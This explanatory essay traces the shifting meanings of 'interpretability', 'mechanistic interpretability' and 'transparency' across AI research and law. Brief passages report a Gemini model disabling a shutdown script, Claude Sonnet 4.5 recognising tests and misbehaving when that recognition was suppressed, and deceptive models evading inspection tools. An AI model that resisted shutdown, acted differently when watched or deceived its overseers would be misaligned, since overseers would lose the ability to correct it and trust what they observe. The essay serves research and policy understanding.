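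In 2021, after moving to Anthropic, Olah and several colleagues published an explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. They compared it to trying to reconstruct human-readable code from a compiled program.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four meanings of the term. Two concern how researchers work and two concern who they are.

| Meaning | What it includes | What it leaves out |
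|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Tests of inputs and outputs, and studies that find only correlations |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Tests of inputs and outputs |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the community that formed around the term | Similar research by established NLP groups |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Nothing in the field |

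A well-known finding about language models fits the narrow technical meaning. Given the letters ABABA, a model can predict B because some of its components locate an earlier A and others retrieve the letter after it. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. The finding would not meet that definition, because it does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it turns the retrieved letter into a prediction.

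The 2018 study of singular and plural subjects by Giulianelli and colleagues is harder to classify. They examined a network's internal states and intervened on them, so their work fits the broad and arguably the narrow technical meanings. It doesn't fit the narrow cultural meaning, because they belonged to the NLP community and published before Olah's term existed.

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the confusion to a move from images to language. In research on images, circuits offered a real alternative to saliency maps. But when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already spent several years studying internal states, individual units and causal effects. The newcomers mostly didn't join them. Many had entered the field from outside because they worried AI might endanger humanity, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, internet forums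 and chat servers. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. One joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing is the use of small classifiers like the one in the 2018 study.

As the technical differences shrank, people relied more on social ones. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research. He counted activation patching, a technique that changes part of a network's internal activity to see what happens, as mechanistic interpretability, but excluded a well-known project that used it. Later, researchers in the community also took up methods related to saliency maps, which Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from.

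Established NLP researchers then adopted the label too, so the term came to cover the whole field. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that these researchers had good reasons to adopt it, since students were excited about mechanistic interpretability and funders gave grants for it. Both authors come from the NLP side of this split, and some of their evidence is colleagues' complaints on social media. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and the odd classifications in Nanda's guide support their view that whether researchers counted as mechanistic no longer depended on their methods.

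"Interpretability" first meant a quality of models and came to mean work on models, including models that lack that quality. "Mechanistic interpretability" first meant a way of working, then the people who worked that way, and then nearly everyone doing related work. Grammar often shows whether "interpretability" means the property or the field, but it doesn't distinguish the four senses of "mechanistic", because the phrase "a mechanistic interpretability paper" looks the same in all of them.

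### Interpretability as something to achieve

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "interpretability" in a third way. He hopes that people can "succeed at interpretability" before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and writes of interpretability "being solved".

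These phrases fit neither of the usual meanings well. A rent formula has the property of interpretability, but nobody would say that its designer had solved interpretability. Nor can anyone solve a field of research. Amodei means a future state in which people can look inside advanced AI systems and learn what they need to know. He also uses the other two senses in the same essay, saying that many risks would be easier to deal with "if the models were interpretable" and urging more researchers to work on interpretability.

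The essay contains more than one standard for reaching the goal. Amodei describes an equivalent of a medical scanner that would fully reveal the inner workings of a model, but he also says that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The second standard is much easier to meet. A tool could find most cases of deception without making the whole model understandable, just as a doctor can use a scan to find most tumours without being able to explain everything a body does. Amodei adds that progress is a matter of degree and that each advance helps. A claim that a company has "achieved interpretability" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which standard the company has met.

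### "Pragmatic" and "ambitious"

Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. At the start of December that year, his team at Google DeepMind, one of the leading teams in the field, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, the team would choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and judge its methods by how well they performed on concrete tasks.

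The team asked itself whether this was still mechanistic interpretability and answered that it was not, adding that the name didn't matter. It acknowledged that the field has no agreed definition and offered one of its own. Research is mechanistic if it uses a model's internals, and it is interpretability if it aims to understand or explain the model's behaviour. This produces four kinds of work:

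| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| With the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Work with "model internals", such as steering |
| Without the model's internals | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

The team gives an example of steering from Anthropic, where researchers tested the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers had used the model's internals to change its behaviour without needing to explain in detail how it worked.

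In Google DeepMind's own example, by contrast, researchers explained a Gemini model's behaviour without looking at the network's internals. They wanted to know why the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the reasoning it wrote out before acting, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the instructions that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

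The team used to concentrate on work that counted as both "mechanistic" and "interpretability". It now includes work that counts as either, so it covers everything in the table except standard machine learning. A researcher on an interpretability team may therefore spend months on steering, which the team's own definition does not count as interpretability. Such researchers share a set of skills and a history, much as Saphra and Wiegreffe observed of the wider community.

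Researchers who still had the original aim now needed an adjective to distinguish it. Four days after the DeepMind post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, defended "ambitious mechanistic interpretability", whose goal is to understand fully how neural networks work. Gao, giving his personal opinion rather than his team's position, argues that full understanding would make it easier to tell why a model behaves as it does, and more likely that safety methods will keep working on future models. The word "ambitious" was unnecessary in 2021, when mechanistic interpretability was defined as reverse-engineering a network.

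One commenter questioned the new label, doubting that any person could hold enough detail in mind to understand a large model fully. The commenter also asked why Gao wouldn't call his work pragmatic if he would settle for good but incomplete answers. Gao acknowledges that he has no watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can still measure progress toward it. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which are fairly large components. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six much smaller parts.

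To get these simpler circuits, however, the team trained new models that were easier to understand instead of analysing existing ones. Gao hopes this approach could lead to "an interpretable GPT-1", an understandable counterpart to OpenAI's first GPT language model. Here "interpretable" again describes a model. Constraining a model during training so that people can follow it is also very close to what Rudin and colleagues mean by interpretable machine learning.

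## What did researchers mean by "transparency", and when did they stop saying it?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, used to call much of their work on understanding models "transparency". They meant seeing how a model works inside, and they often wrote "transparency and interpretability" as if it were a single term. Many of them seem to have dropped "transparency" around 2022, though some never did. The evidence for this change is a set of examples and one small tally of titles.

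### Seeing how a system works

Researchers called software transparent years before deep networks became common. In a 2007 paper on recommender systems (software that suggests films or products), Tintarev and Masthoff wrote that transparency "explains how the system works". Clinciu and Hastie (2019) quote this definition in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*. They use "transparency" as the broadest term and treat intelligibility, explainability and interpretability as facets of it.

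Others used the word more narrowly. Lipton used it to mean the opposite of a black box. Mittelstadt and colleagues were stricter, according to Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (2022), and called a model transparent only if a person can understand how the whole model works. Graziani and colleagues also observe that papers on methods often use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" interchangeably.

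When alignment researchers wrote about transparency, they had in mind the inside of the model. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when a trained network would itself become an optimiser, searching for ways to reach some objective, and what that objective would be. They described these as questions for the "safety and transparency" of advanced systems.

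### What transparency tools were for

That November, Evan Hubinger repeatedly used the phrase "transparency and interpretability" in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He used it to describe Olah's work, and wrote that Olah saw four ways such research could improve the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work).

The first was auditing. Developers would examine what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous they would discard the model and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered an image network, perhaps so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network got wrong.

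Researchers could also use the tools to design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah compared this to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge, they will notice when nobody has done so.

A third use was to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The risk is that the model learns only to look transparent. Finally, people might use a model as a "microscope" by training it to make predictions, looking inside to see what it had learned about the world, and then deciding for themselves what to do. Olah doubted that such systems could compete with AI agents that act on their own.

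Hubinger didn't distinguish between "transparency" and "interpretability". He wrote of "interpretability tools" when discussing auditing and "transparency tools" when discussing design. He warned that the whole post was his interpretation of Olah, so it is better evidence of Hubinger's vocabulary than of Olah's. The one passage he quotes from Olah and his co-authors about feedback refers to "interpretability interfaces".

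### The tech tree

Hubinger was still pairing "transparency" with "interpretability" in June 2022, in the title of *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. In a strategy game, a tech tree shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. Hubinger's tree shows which problems he expected researchers to solve on the way to understanding advanced AI well enough to trust it. The names of those problems use only "transparency".

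Hubinger distinguishes three ways to get a transparent model. People can inspect it after training (inspection transparency), reward it for being transparent during training (training-enforced transparency), or give it a structure that is easier to understand from the start (architectural transparency). The third way produces something similar to what Rudin calls an interpretable model. Hubinger thought architectural transparency would be useful but insufficient, and mostly left it out of the tree.

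He also separates best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means working out what a chosen part of a model does, while worst-case transparency means establishing whether something exists anywhere in the model. Someone who understands a hundred parts of a network perfectly still can't rule out a dangerous plan in the parts she hasn't examined. Safety mostly requires worst-case transparency, because a model is safe only if no part of it is dangerous.

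Another problem arises when developers train a model against their own tools. For example, if they penalise a model whenever the tools detect that it cares about gold coins, the model might stop caring about them, or it might keep caring in a way the tools can't detect. Hubinger calls tools that stay accurate under this pressure "robust-to-training", and he reported that researchers had made essentially no progress on them.

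The tree starts with understanding the individual parts of a trained model. Hubinger's examples of good work at this level come from the circuits research by Olah and others, who already called it mechanistic interpretability. At the sixth level, researchers could reliably train a model not to think in a particular way, provided the model isn't deceptive. If they could do this, Hubinger would start to believe that solving alignment was within reach. Deceptive models, which behave well in training in order to manipulate it, are harder still. A model that knew about the tools used to inspect it might evade them by not thinking about deception very often.

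"Transparency" was ambiguous in the same way as "interpretability". Hubinger used it to mean a quality of models, a kind of research, and a goal. He called transparency the necessary condition "least likely to be solved by default", and Amodei later wrote similarly of interpretability "being solved".

### Where the two words differed

Some alignment researchers did distinguish the words. *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, announced a blog post by one of the center's researchers. By Saphra and Wiegreffe's dating, Olah and his colleagues began using the term "mechanistic interpretability" more than a year and a half later.

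One participant in a forum discussion used "mechanistic transparency" to mean understanding a program's internal structure and how it would behave on any input, as people can with a small decision tree or a standard sorting algorithm. Interpretability, in their view, more typically meant finding out why an AI did something on a particular input. In this usage, "transparency" was the more demanding term, and a saliency map would provide only interpretability.

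Another discussion concerned whether transparency is something a system does or something people achieve by examining it. Ajeya Cotra, who was drafting a blog post on language models, wanted a name for the kind of transparency she hoped to see. One participant described the goal as asking GPT to apply its medical knowledge, having it comply, and knowing that it had complied. Tools for looking inside GPT would probably help, but the goal was for GPT to be frank. The participant objected that "transparency", "legibility" and similar words suggest a person with a magnifying glass reading what is happening inside a chip. "Frankness", "forthrightness" and "openness" came up as alternatives. Rob Bensinger said that he and a colleague already preferred "understandability", to avoid sounding as if they meant ordinary machine-learning transparency work.

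A model that always answered questions about itself honestly would have the openness Cotra was trying to name, even if nobody could follow its calculations. "Interpretability" is therefore not a good replacement for "transparency" in that sense.

Someone in the same discussion distinguished "passive" from "active" transparency without defining either. They expected passive transparency to remain cruder but go wrong in far fewer ways, and active transparency to be shakier and possibly hide fatal problems. Another participant guessed that inspecting a model and training it to be transparent would both mostly count as active, while designing a transparent architecture would mostly count as passive. Counting inspection as active is surprising, since a model doesn't have to do anything while people inspect it.

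### A topic page changes its name

On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, editors renamed the topic page on interpretability and dropped "transparency" from its definition. Early versions in the page's revision history begin "Transparency and interpretability is the ability" of outside observers to understand an AI system's inner workings. The singular verb suggests that the editors thought of the pair as one thing. They later replaced "and" with a slash. The current version, *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, defines "interpretability" alone in otherwise identical words.

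The revision text has no dates, but other pages narrow down when the heading changed. *AI interpretability*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, cites the page as "Transparency / Interpretability (ML & AI)" and dates it to 1 August 2020. That entry was last edited on 9 May 2022. The new name appears in a list of topics from LessWrong, the larger discussion site that shares posts with the Alignment Forum, and the ages of the posts beside it date the list to about 20 December 2022. The editors therefore changed the heading between August 2020 and December 2022. The old name lasted longer in a table on LessWrong's main AI page, which still included it in a revision history that runs to April 2023.

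A few volunteers can rename a page, so the change shows what they thought readers would look for rather than what most researchers wrote. They also kept the adjective "transparent" in the text under the new heading, which as of January 2025 still described present-day systems as "typically not very transparent or interpretable".

### What "transparency techniques" became

A 2026 LessWrong post for newcomers, *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, gives a more direct account. Its author thinks that two changes of name happened together:

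| Kind of work | Earlier name | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour | "Transparency techniques" | "Mech interp" |
| Reverse-engineering a network into parts that people can understand | "Mech interp" | "Ambitious mech interp" |

For the second row, the author quotes papers from 2022 and 2023 that define mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering. The author's only support for the first row is one sentence in brackets, which begins "I think" and gives no examples. Hubinger's posts partly support the first row. His transparency tools included any way of looking inside a model, including reverse-engineering, so the old term covered both rows.

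One reader replied that they would rather use "interpretability" for looking at weights and activations to learn useful things, and gave "transparency" and "white-box techniques" as other names for it. At least this reader, then, still used "transparency" as a synonym in 2026. "White-box", the opposite of "black-box", also appears in a survey of safety research, Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*.

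### Counting the words

Several studies have counted words in this area, but they left out "transparency":

- *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) searched papers from several research communities for words containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh". Words of the first kind were most frequent in cognitive science, and the other two showed a similar pattern.
- Leblanc compared papers on interpretability and explainability by year, using their titles and abstracts.
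- Graziani and colleagues found that papers containing terms such as "interpretable AI" or "explainability" more than tripled between 2010 and 2020.
- *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counted publications since 2015 on explainable, interpretable and trustworthy AI, and found that explainable AI greatly outnumbered the other two.

Counts of these words cannot show how often researchers discussed an idea, because researchers use the words in different senses. Clinciu and Hastie recommended an empirical analysis of the terms, including "transparency", but left it for future work.

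The titles of forum posts provide a little evidence. These are the numbers of titles containing each word among the posts that come first in LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)*:

| Year of post | "Transparency" | "Interpretability" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 3 | 4 |
| 2022 | 1 | 13 |
| 2023–2025 | 0 | 33 |

The only 2022 title with "transparency" is that of Hubinger's tech tree, and it also contains "interpretability". The figures fit a change around 2022, but they are weak evidence. The list isn't a random sample, people may be less likely to file a post about transparency under a topic called "Interpretability", and the "transparency" column never had more than a few titles. The biggest change is that people wrote many more posts about interpretability.

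In August 2026, LessWrong's full list of topics showed 1,493 posts under "Interpretability (ML & AI)" and included no topic for transparency in AI. The only topic with "transparency" in its name was "Illusion of Transparency", a psychological term for people's tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what they are thinking.

### Researchers who kept the word

Some alignment researchers kept using "transparency" after 2022. In 2023, Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency*, about the representations inside neural networks. Many others would have called this work interpretability.

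The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "transparency" as a broader term than "interpretability". In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he divides the methods for making AI safe into "behavioral science", which is about how AI systems behave, and "transparency tools", which are about their internal cognition. Interpretability, which he describes as making machine-learning systems less like black boxes, is one approach to transparency. Another is "open agency", in which developers build a more transparent agent out of components that are still black boxes. For example, several opaque models might pass written plans to one another, so that people could read the plans without understanding any of the models.

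Researchers who study fairness and accountability in computing have kept "transparency" in the name of their main conference, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Work on explaining models also appears there. The survey *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* cites a tutorial on explainable AI in industry from the 2020 conference in Barcelona.

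## What does "transparency" mean in law, and did that drive researchers away from the word?

In law, "transparency" usually means that an organisation has to disclose information about an AI system, which it can often do without understanding how the model works. No researcher seems to have cited dislike of these legal associations as a reason for avoiding the word. That explanation for its decline among researchers is plausible, but others fit the record better.

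### From anti-corruption campaigns to algorithms

"Transparency" was a political word long before anyone wrote laws about AI. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, trace its political use to the 1990s, when campaign groups and international institutions used it in their work against corruption. It also became a catchword in economic debate, particularly in connection with the financial crises of the mid-1990s. Economists associated it with deals in which one side knows more than the other.

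Larsson and Heintz also searched an index of scientific journals and found almost no uses of "transparency" before 1970. Use rose rapidly from the 1990s, reaching nearly 7,000 publications in 2018. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the word was most common in physics, where it describes materials that let light through.

By 2019, people were applying the political sense of "transparency" to AI. An expert group advising the European Commission made transparency one of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and a study of 84 sets of ethics guidelines found that transparency was the most common principle.

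Policy writers also speak of "algorithmic transparency", but in a different sense from Lipton's. Larsson and Heintz describe a report on the subject that lists seven matters to address. Only one is the algorithm itself, and the others are data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. In Lipton's sense, the rent formula has algorithmic transparency if mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even if the landlord keeps the formula secret. A policy writer would say it has none until the landlord discloses how he sets the rent.

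### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, includes a principle of transparency. It requires information for the public, or for the people whose data an organisation uses, to be concise, easy to find and easy to understand. The principle applies to how this information is communicated, not to how a model works.

When an organisation fully automates a decision with serious effects, such as refusing someone credit, it must also tell the person that the decision is automated, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences.

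Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer reported in *Get Your Act Together* (2023) that the existence and scope of such a right were still in dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The firm replied that the logic was a trade secret and that it had already given her enough information. It had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

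A court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm should have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, and the value the firm had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's answer.

The Court of Justice confirmed that people like CK have a right to an explanation. Even if its model is complicated, the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

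The Court also ruled that if a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country can't exempt trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria had done.

So the organisation must give the person affected by the decision reasons she can understand well enough to contest. She doesn't have to understand the whole model. The organisation may not have to either, since it can rerun the model with different data to see how the result would have changed. But the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that only sounds right. This requirement is close to what researchers call faithfulness, and a firm that has no idea how its network uses people's data would find it hard to show that its explanation is faithful. The Court didn't decide how well the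 firm must understand a complex model.

### Articles 13 and 50 of the EU's AI Act

*Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the EU's AI Act of 2024, quotes the Act's definition of transparency, which combines several ideas. Developers and users of AI should work "in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability". They should also tell people when they are dealing with an AI, tell deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) what the system can and can't do, and tell affected people their rights. Explainability concerns how a system reaches its outputs, but most of the definition is about informing people that they are dealing with an AI, what it can do, and what rights they have.

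Article 13 applies to high-risk systems. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the company that developed it is the provider and the bank is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the bank "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must describe features that help to explain the output. Article 13 itself doesn't require the provider or the bank to tell the loan applicant anything.

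This article combines the legal and research ideas, because the provider has a duty to the deployer and fulfils it only if the deployer can interpret the system's output. But a person can interpret an output without being able to interpret the model. A bank employee can interpret a score of 0.8 if she knows that about 80% of applicants with that score repaid their loans and that the score is less reliable for people under 25, even if she has no idea how the system calculated it.

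The Act's preamble sets a more demanding aim, that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 72*). Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties of their own. Article 13 could therefore be read narrowly, as requiring only a good guide to the scores, or broadly, as also requiring the provider to explain how the system arrives at them. The Commission's short summary of the article, which isn't binding either, mentions only understanding the outputs.

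Courts won't have to choose between these readings for some time. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety rules.

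Article 50, by contrast, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The European Commission's *Article 50* page sets out who has to tell whom:

| Who | Must do what |
|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or similar system | Make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
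| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin |
| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it |
| Deployer of a system that makes deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| Deployer who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

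There are other exceptions, such as for some police uses. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs, and companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. None of these duties requires anyone to understand how a model works internally. A company can label every image its model produces without knowing how the model produces them.

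### California's transparency act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The act applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it places additional duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a "transparency report" with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a document explaining how they manage such risks.

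Some information goes only to the government. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. In the documents they publish, developers may black out trade secrets or security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

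The act doesn't define "transparency". It defines "model weight", but mainly to protect the weights from theft and tampering. Large developers must describe how they secure weights they haven't released. A company can therefore comply with this transparency law while keeping all its weights secret.

A developer can also comply with the act without doing any interpretability research. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Interpretability tools might help detect such deception, but the act doesn't require developers to use them.

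*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, says the purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches.

### How the US standards agency defines the three words

In its guidance on managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to separate transparency, explainability and interpretability by connecting each word with a question (*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023). NIST is now revising the guidance.

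| Word | NIST's question | NIST's meaning | Nearest usage among researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it | Tomsett and colleagues' "transparency", which includes information about training data |
| Explainability | How did the system reach a decision? | A representation of the mechanisms behind its operation | Lipton's "transparency"; Gambhir and colleagues' "interpretability" |
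| Interpretability | Why, and what does it mean for the user? | The meaning of an output in view of the system's purpose | Broniatowski's "interpretation" |

If a bank refused an applicant a loan, it would provide transparency by telling her that a model assessed her and what data the model used. It would provide explainability by showing how the model combined the data, and interpretability by telling her what her score means for someone seeking a loan.

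Many researchers would find this division odd. A researcher who traces how a language model handles plural subjects calls her work interpretability, but under NIST's definitions her results would contribute to explainability. NIST's three categories also overlap, since its account of transparency includes the structure of the model as well as design decisions, training data and who decided to deploy the system.

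An earlier NIST draft (2021) defined transparency in a way closer to the idea of legal supervision, by whether a system's output is enough "to evaluate compliance". It defined explainability by whether people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability by whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision.

Gyevnar and colleagues argue that such differences are partly unavoidable. Researchers in explainable AI treat transparency as a property of an algorithm. For lawyers, it concerns relations between a system and its developers, users and owners, and it is usually a means to another end, such as working out who is to blame when something goes wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues warn computer scientists against reading broad legal requirements as engineering instructions.

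### A published network and a secret scorecard

Two invented companies show how far the legal and research senses can diverge. Both assess people who want to borrow money.

The first company uses a large neural network and publishes everything about it, including the weights, the training data, the test results, the known risks and the names of the people who approved it. Few models are more transparent in the sense of disclosure, but researchers would still call this one a black box because nobody understands how it reaches its scores.

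The second company uses a scorecard, which it keeps secret:

score = 40 + 2 × (full years at current address, up to 10) + 15 (if employed) − 25 (if the person has left a bill unpaid in the past three years)

The company accepts anyone with at least 60 points. Its owner understands the scorecard completely and can calculate any score in her head. The scorecard is simulatable and decomposable, so it is transparent to her in the research sense. Applicants see only a yes or a no, so it is a black box to them, and the company has disclosed nothing about how it works.

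Suppose a woman with a job and no unpaid bills applies to the second company a year after moving house. Her score is 40 + 2 + 15 = 57, so the company rejects her. She would have had 59 points after two years at the same address and 61 after three. If the decision is fully automated, the company owes her an explanation under the GDPR. It could tell her that it counted her job, her bills and her time at her address, and that it would have accepted her after three years there. This would be close to the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

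Sending her only the scorecard might not be enough. The judgment rejects the mere communication of a "complex mathematical formula", and the scorecard isn't complex. But the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), leaves out "complex" and describes the mere communication of an algorithm as insufficient. Adding a sentence in plain words would be safer.

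If the first company rejected her too, it couldn't satisfy the law by pointing to the weights on its website. It could run her application again with different facts and perhaps find that three years at her address would have reversed the decision. She might then receive much the same letter from both companies, with nothing to show her that only one of them understands its model.

The second company could make its model understandable to nearly everyone by publishing three lines. The first has already published everything, so it would need interpretability research or a simpler model.

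### When explanations replace disclosure

Some legal scholars fear that "explainability" is displacing "transparency" in law, and that companies will keep their systems secret as a result. This is the opposite of the worry that researchers supposedly have.

They distinguish between disclosing a thing and describing it. Outsiders can examine the records a company discloses, but if the company only explains its decisions, it chooses what to include and people have to trust it about the rest. Post-hoc explanations make it easier to describe without disclosing, because a company can publish them and keep the model hidden.

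A common reply is that raw disclosure is useless to ordinary people because they can't read code or weights. The scholars answer that journalists, regulators and academics can examine it on their behalf. This answer is convincing for the secret scorecard, where a reporter could find an unfair rule in minutes. It is less convincing for the large network, although outsiders with access to the network could at least test it for discrimination using thousands of invented applicants.

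CK's case shows this danger, because the description she received of her credit assessment didn't match the assessment that had lost her the contract. Under the 2025 ruling, a court or authority can inspect what a firm claims is secret and use it to check the firm's explanation, but the customer may still see only the explanation.

Gyevnar and colleagues report a related warning by Edwards and Veale that a right to an explanation could become an "illusion". Companies might keep making poor automated decisions as long as they give people some explanation, even one that doesn't help them challenge the result. Larsson and Heintz likewise argue that policymakers need a broader idea than explainability, one that also covers trade secrets, the trade in personal data and how well the public understands algorithms.

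If these scholars are right, researchers' vocabulary has been spreading into law. The AI Act defines transparency partly as explainability, and Article 13 refers to interpreting outputs. A researcher who dropped "transparency" to avoid legal associations would have found that the replacement words had them too.

### Looking for the reason in researchers' own words

No researcher is known to have said that legal connotations drove them away from the word "transparency", which would be the best evidence that this happened. This finding is tentative because people often discuss terminology in chats, comments and conversations that leave little trace. The editors who removed "transparency" from the Alignment Forum's topic page left no evident explanation.

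The closest thing to a first-hand reason for avoiding "transparency" comes from Rob Bensinger, who didn't want to sound as if he meant ordinary machine-learning transparency work. He was objecting to the word's technical sense, whereas the legal explanation predicts that researchers would object to its legal sense.

*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) comes a little closer to a legal concern in saying that interpretability "isn't just about satisfying regulators", but that remark is about interpretability, not transparency. The paper still uses the word "transparency", arguing that "internal transparency" is a basic requirement for aligned systems. The word "internal" may be meant to distinguish the insides of a model from a company's disclosures, though the paper doesn't give this as the reason.

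The online explainer *What is the difference between verifiability, interpretability, transparency, and explainability?* uses "verifiability" to mean third-party checks on developers' claims. It groups "transparency" with "interpretability" and "explainability" as words for humans understanding models. Its writer evidently didn't think of transparency mainly as a duty to disclose.

Researchers on fairness and accountability work closest to the law, yet they kept "transparency" in the name of their main conference. If legal associations had driven researchers away from the word, this group should have dropped it first. They may have kept it, though, because the broader meaning suits them, since they study disclosure as well as models.

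The use of "explainability" is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid legal associations. The GDPR debate linked the word strongly with law, yet this appealed to researchers in explainable AI, who Gyevnar and colleagues note have continually cited the "right to explanation" to justify their work. Amodei also argues for "interpretability" partly on legal grounds, saying that the opacity of models is "literally a legal blocker" to using them in some areas, such as mortgages.

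### Do the dates fit?

The change in wording took place among several groups of researchers at different times, so no single law can account for all of it.

| Year | Law and policy | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR (April) | ICML hosts a workshop on human interpretability (June) |
| 2018 | The GDPR takes effect (May) | A Berkeley researcher writes about "mechanistic transparency" |
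| 2019 | The EU's expert group makes transparency a requirement for trustworthy AI (April) | Hubinger writes of "transparency and interpretability" (November) |
| 2020 | The Commission's white paper on AI repeats the requirement (February) | Olah and others use "mechanistic interpretability" (March); the ACL conference has an interpretability track |
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act (April) | Olah's group begins its work on language models |
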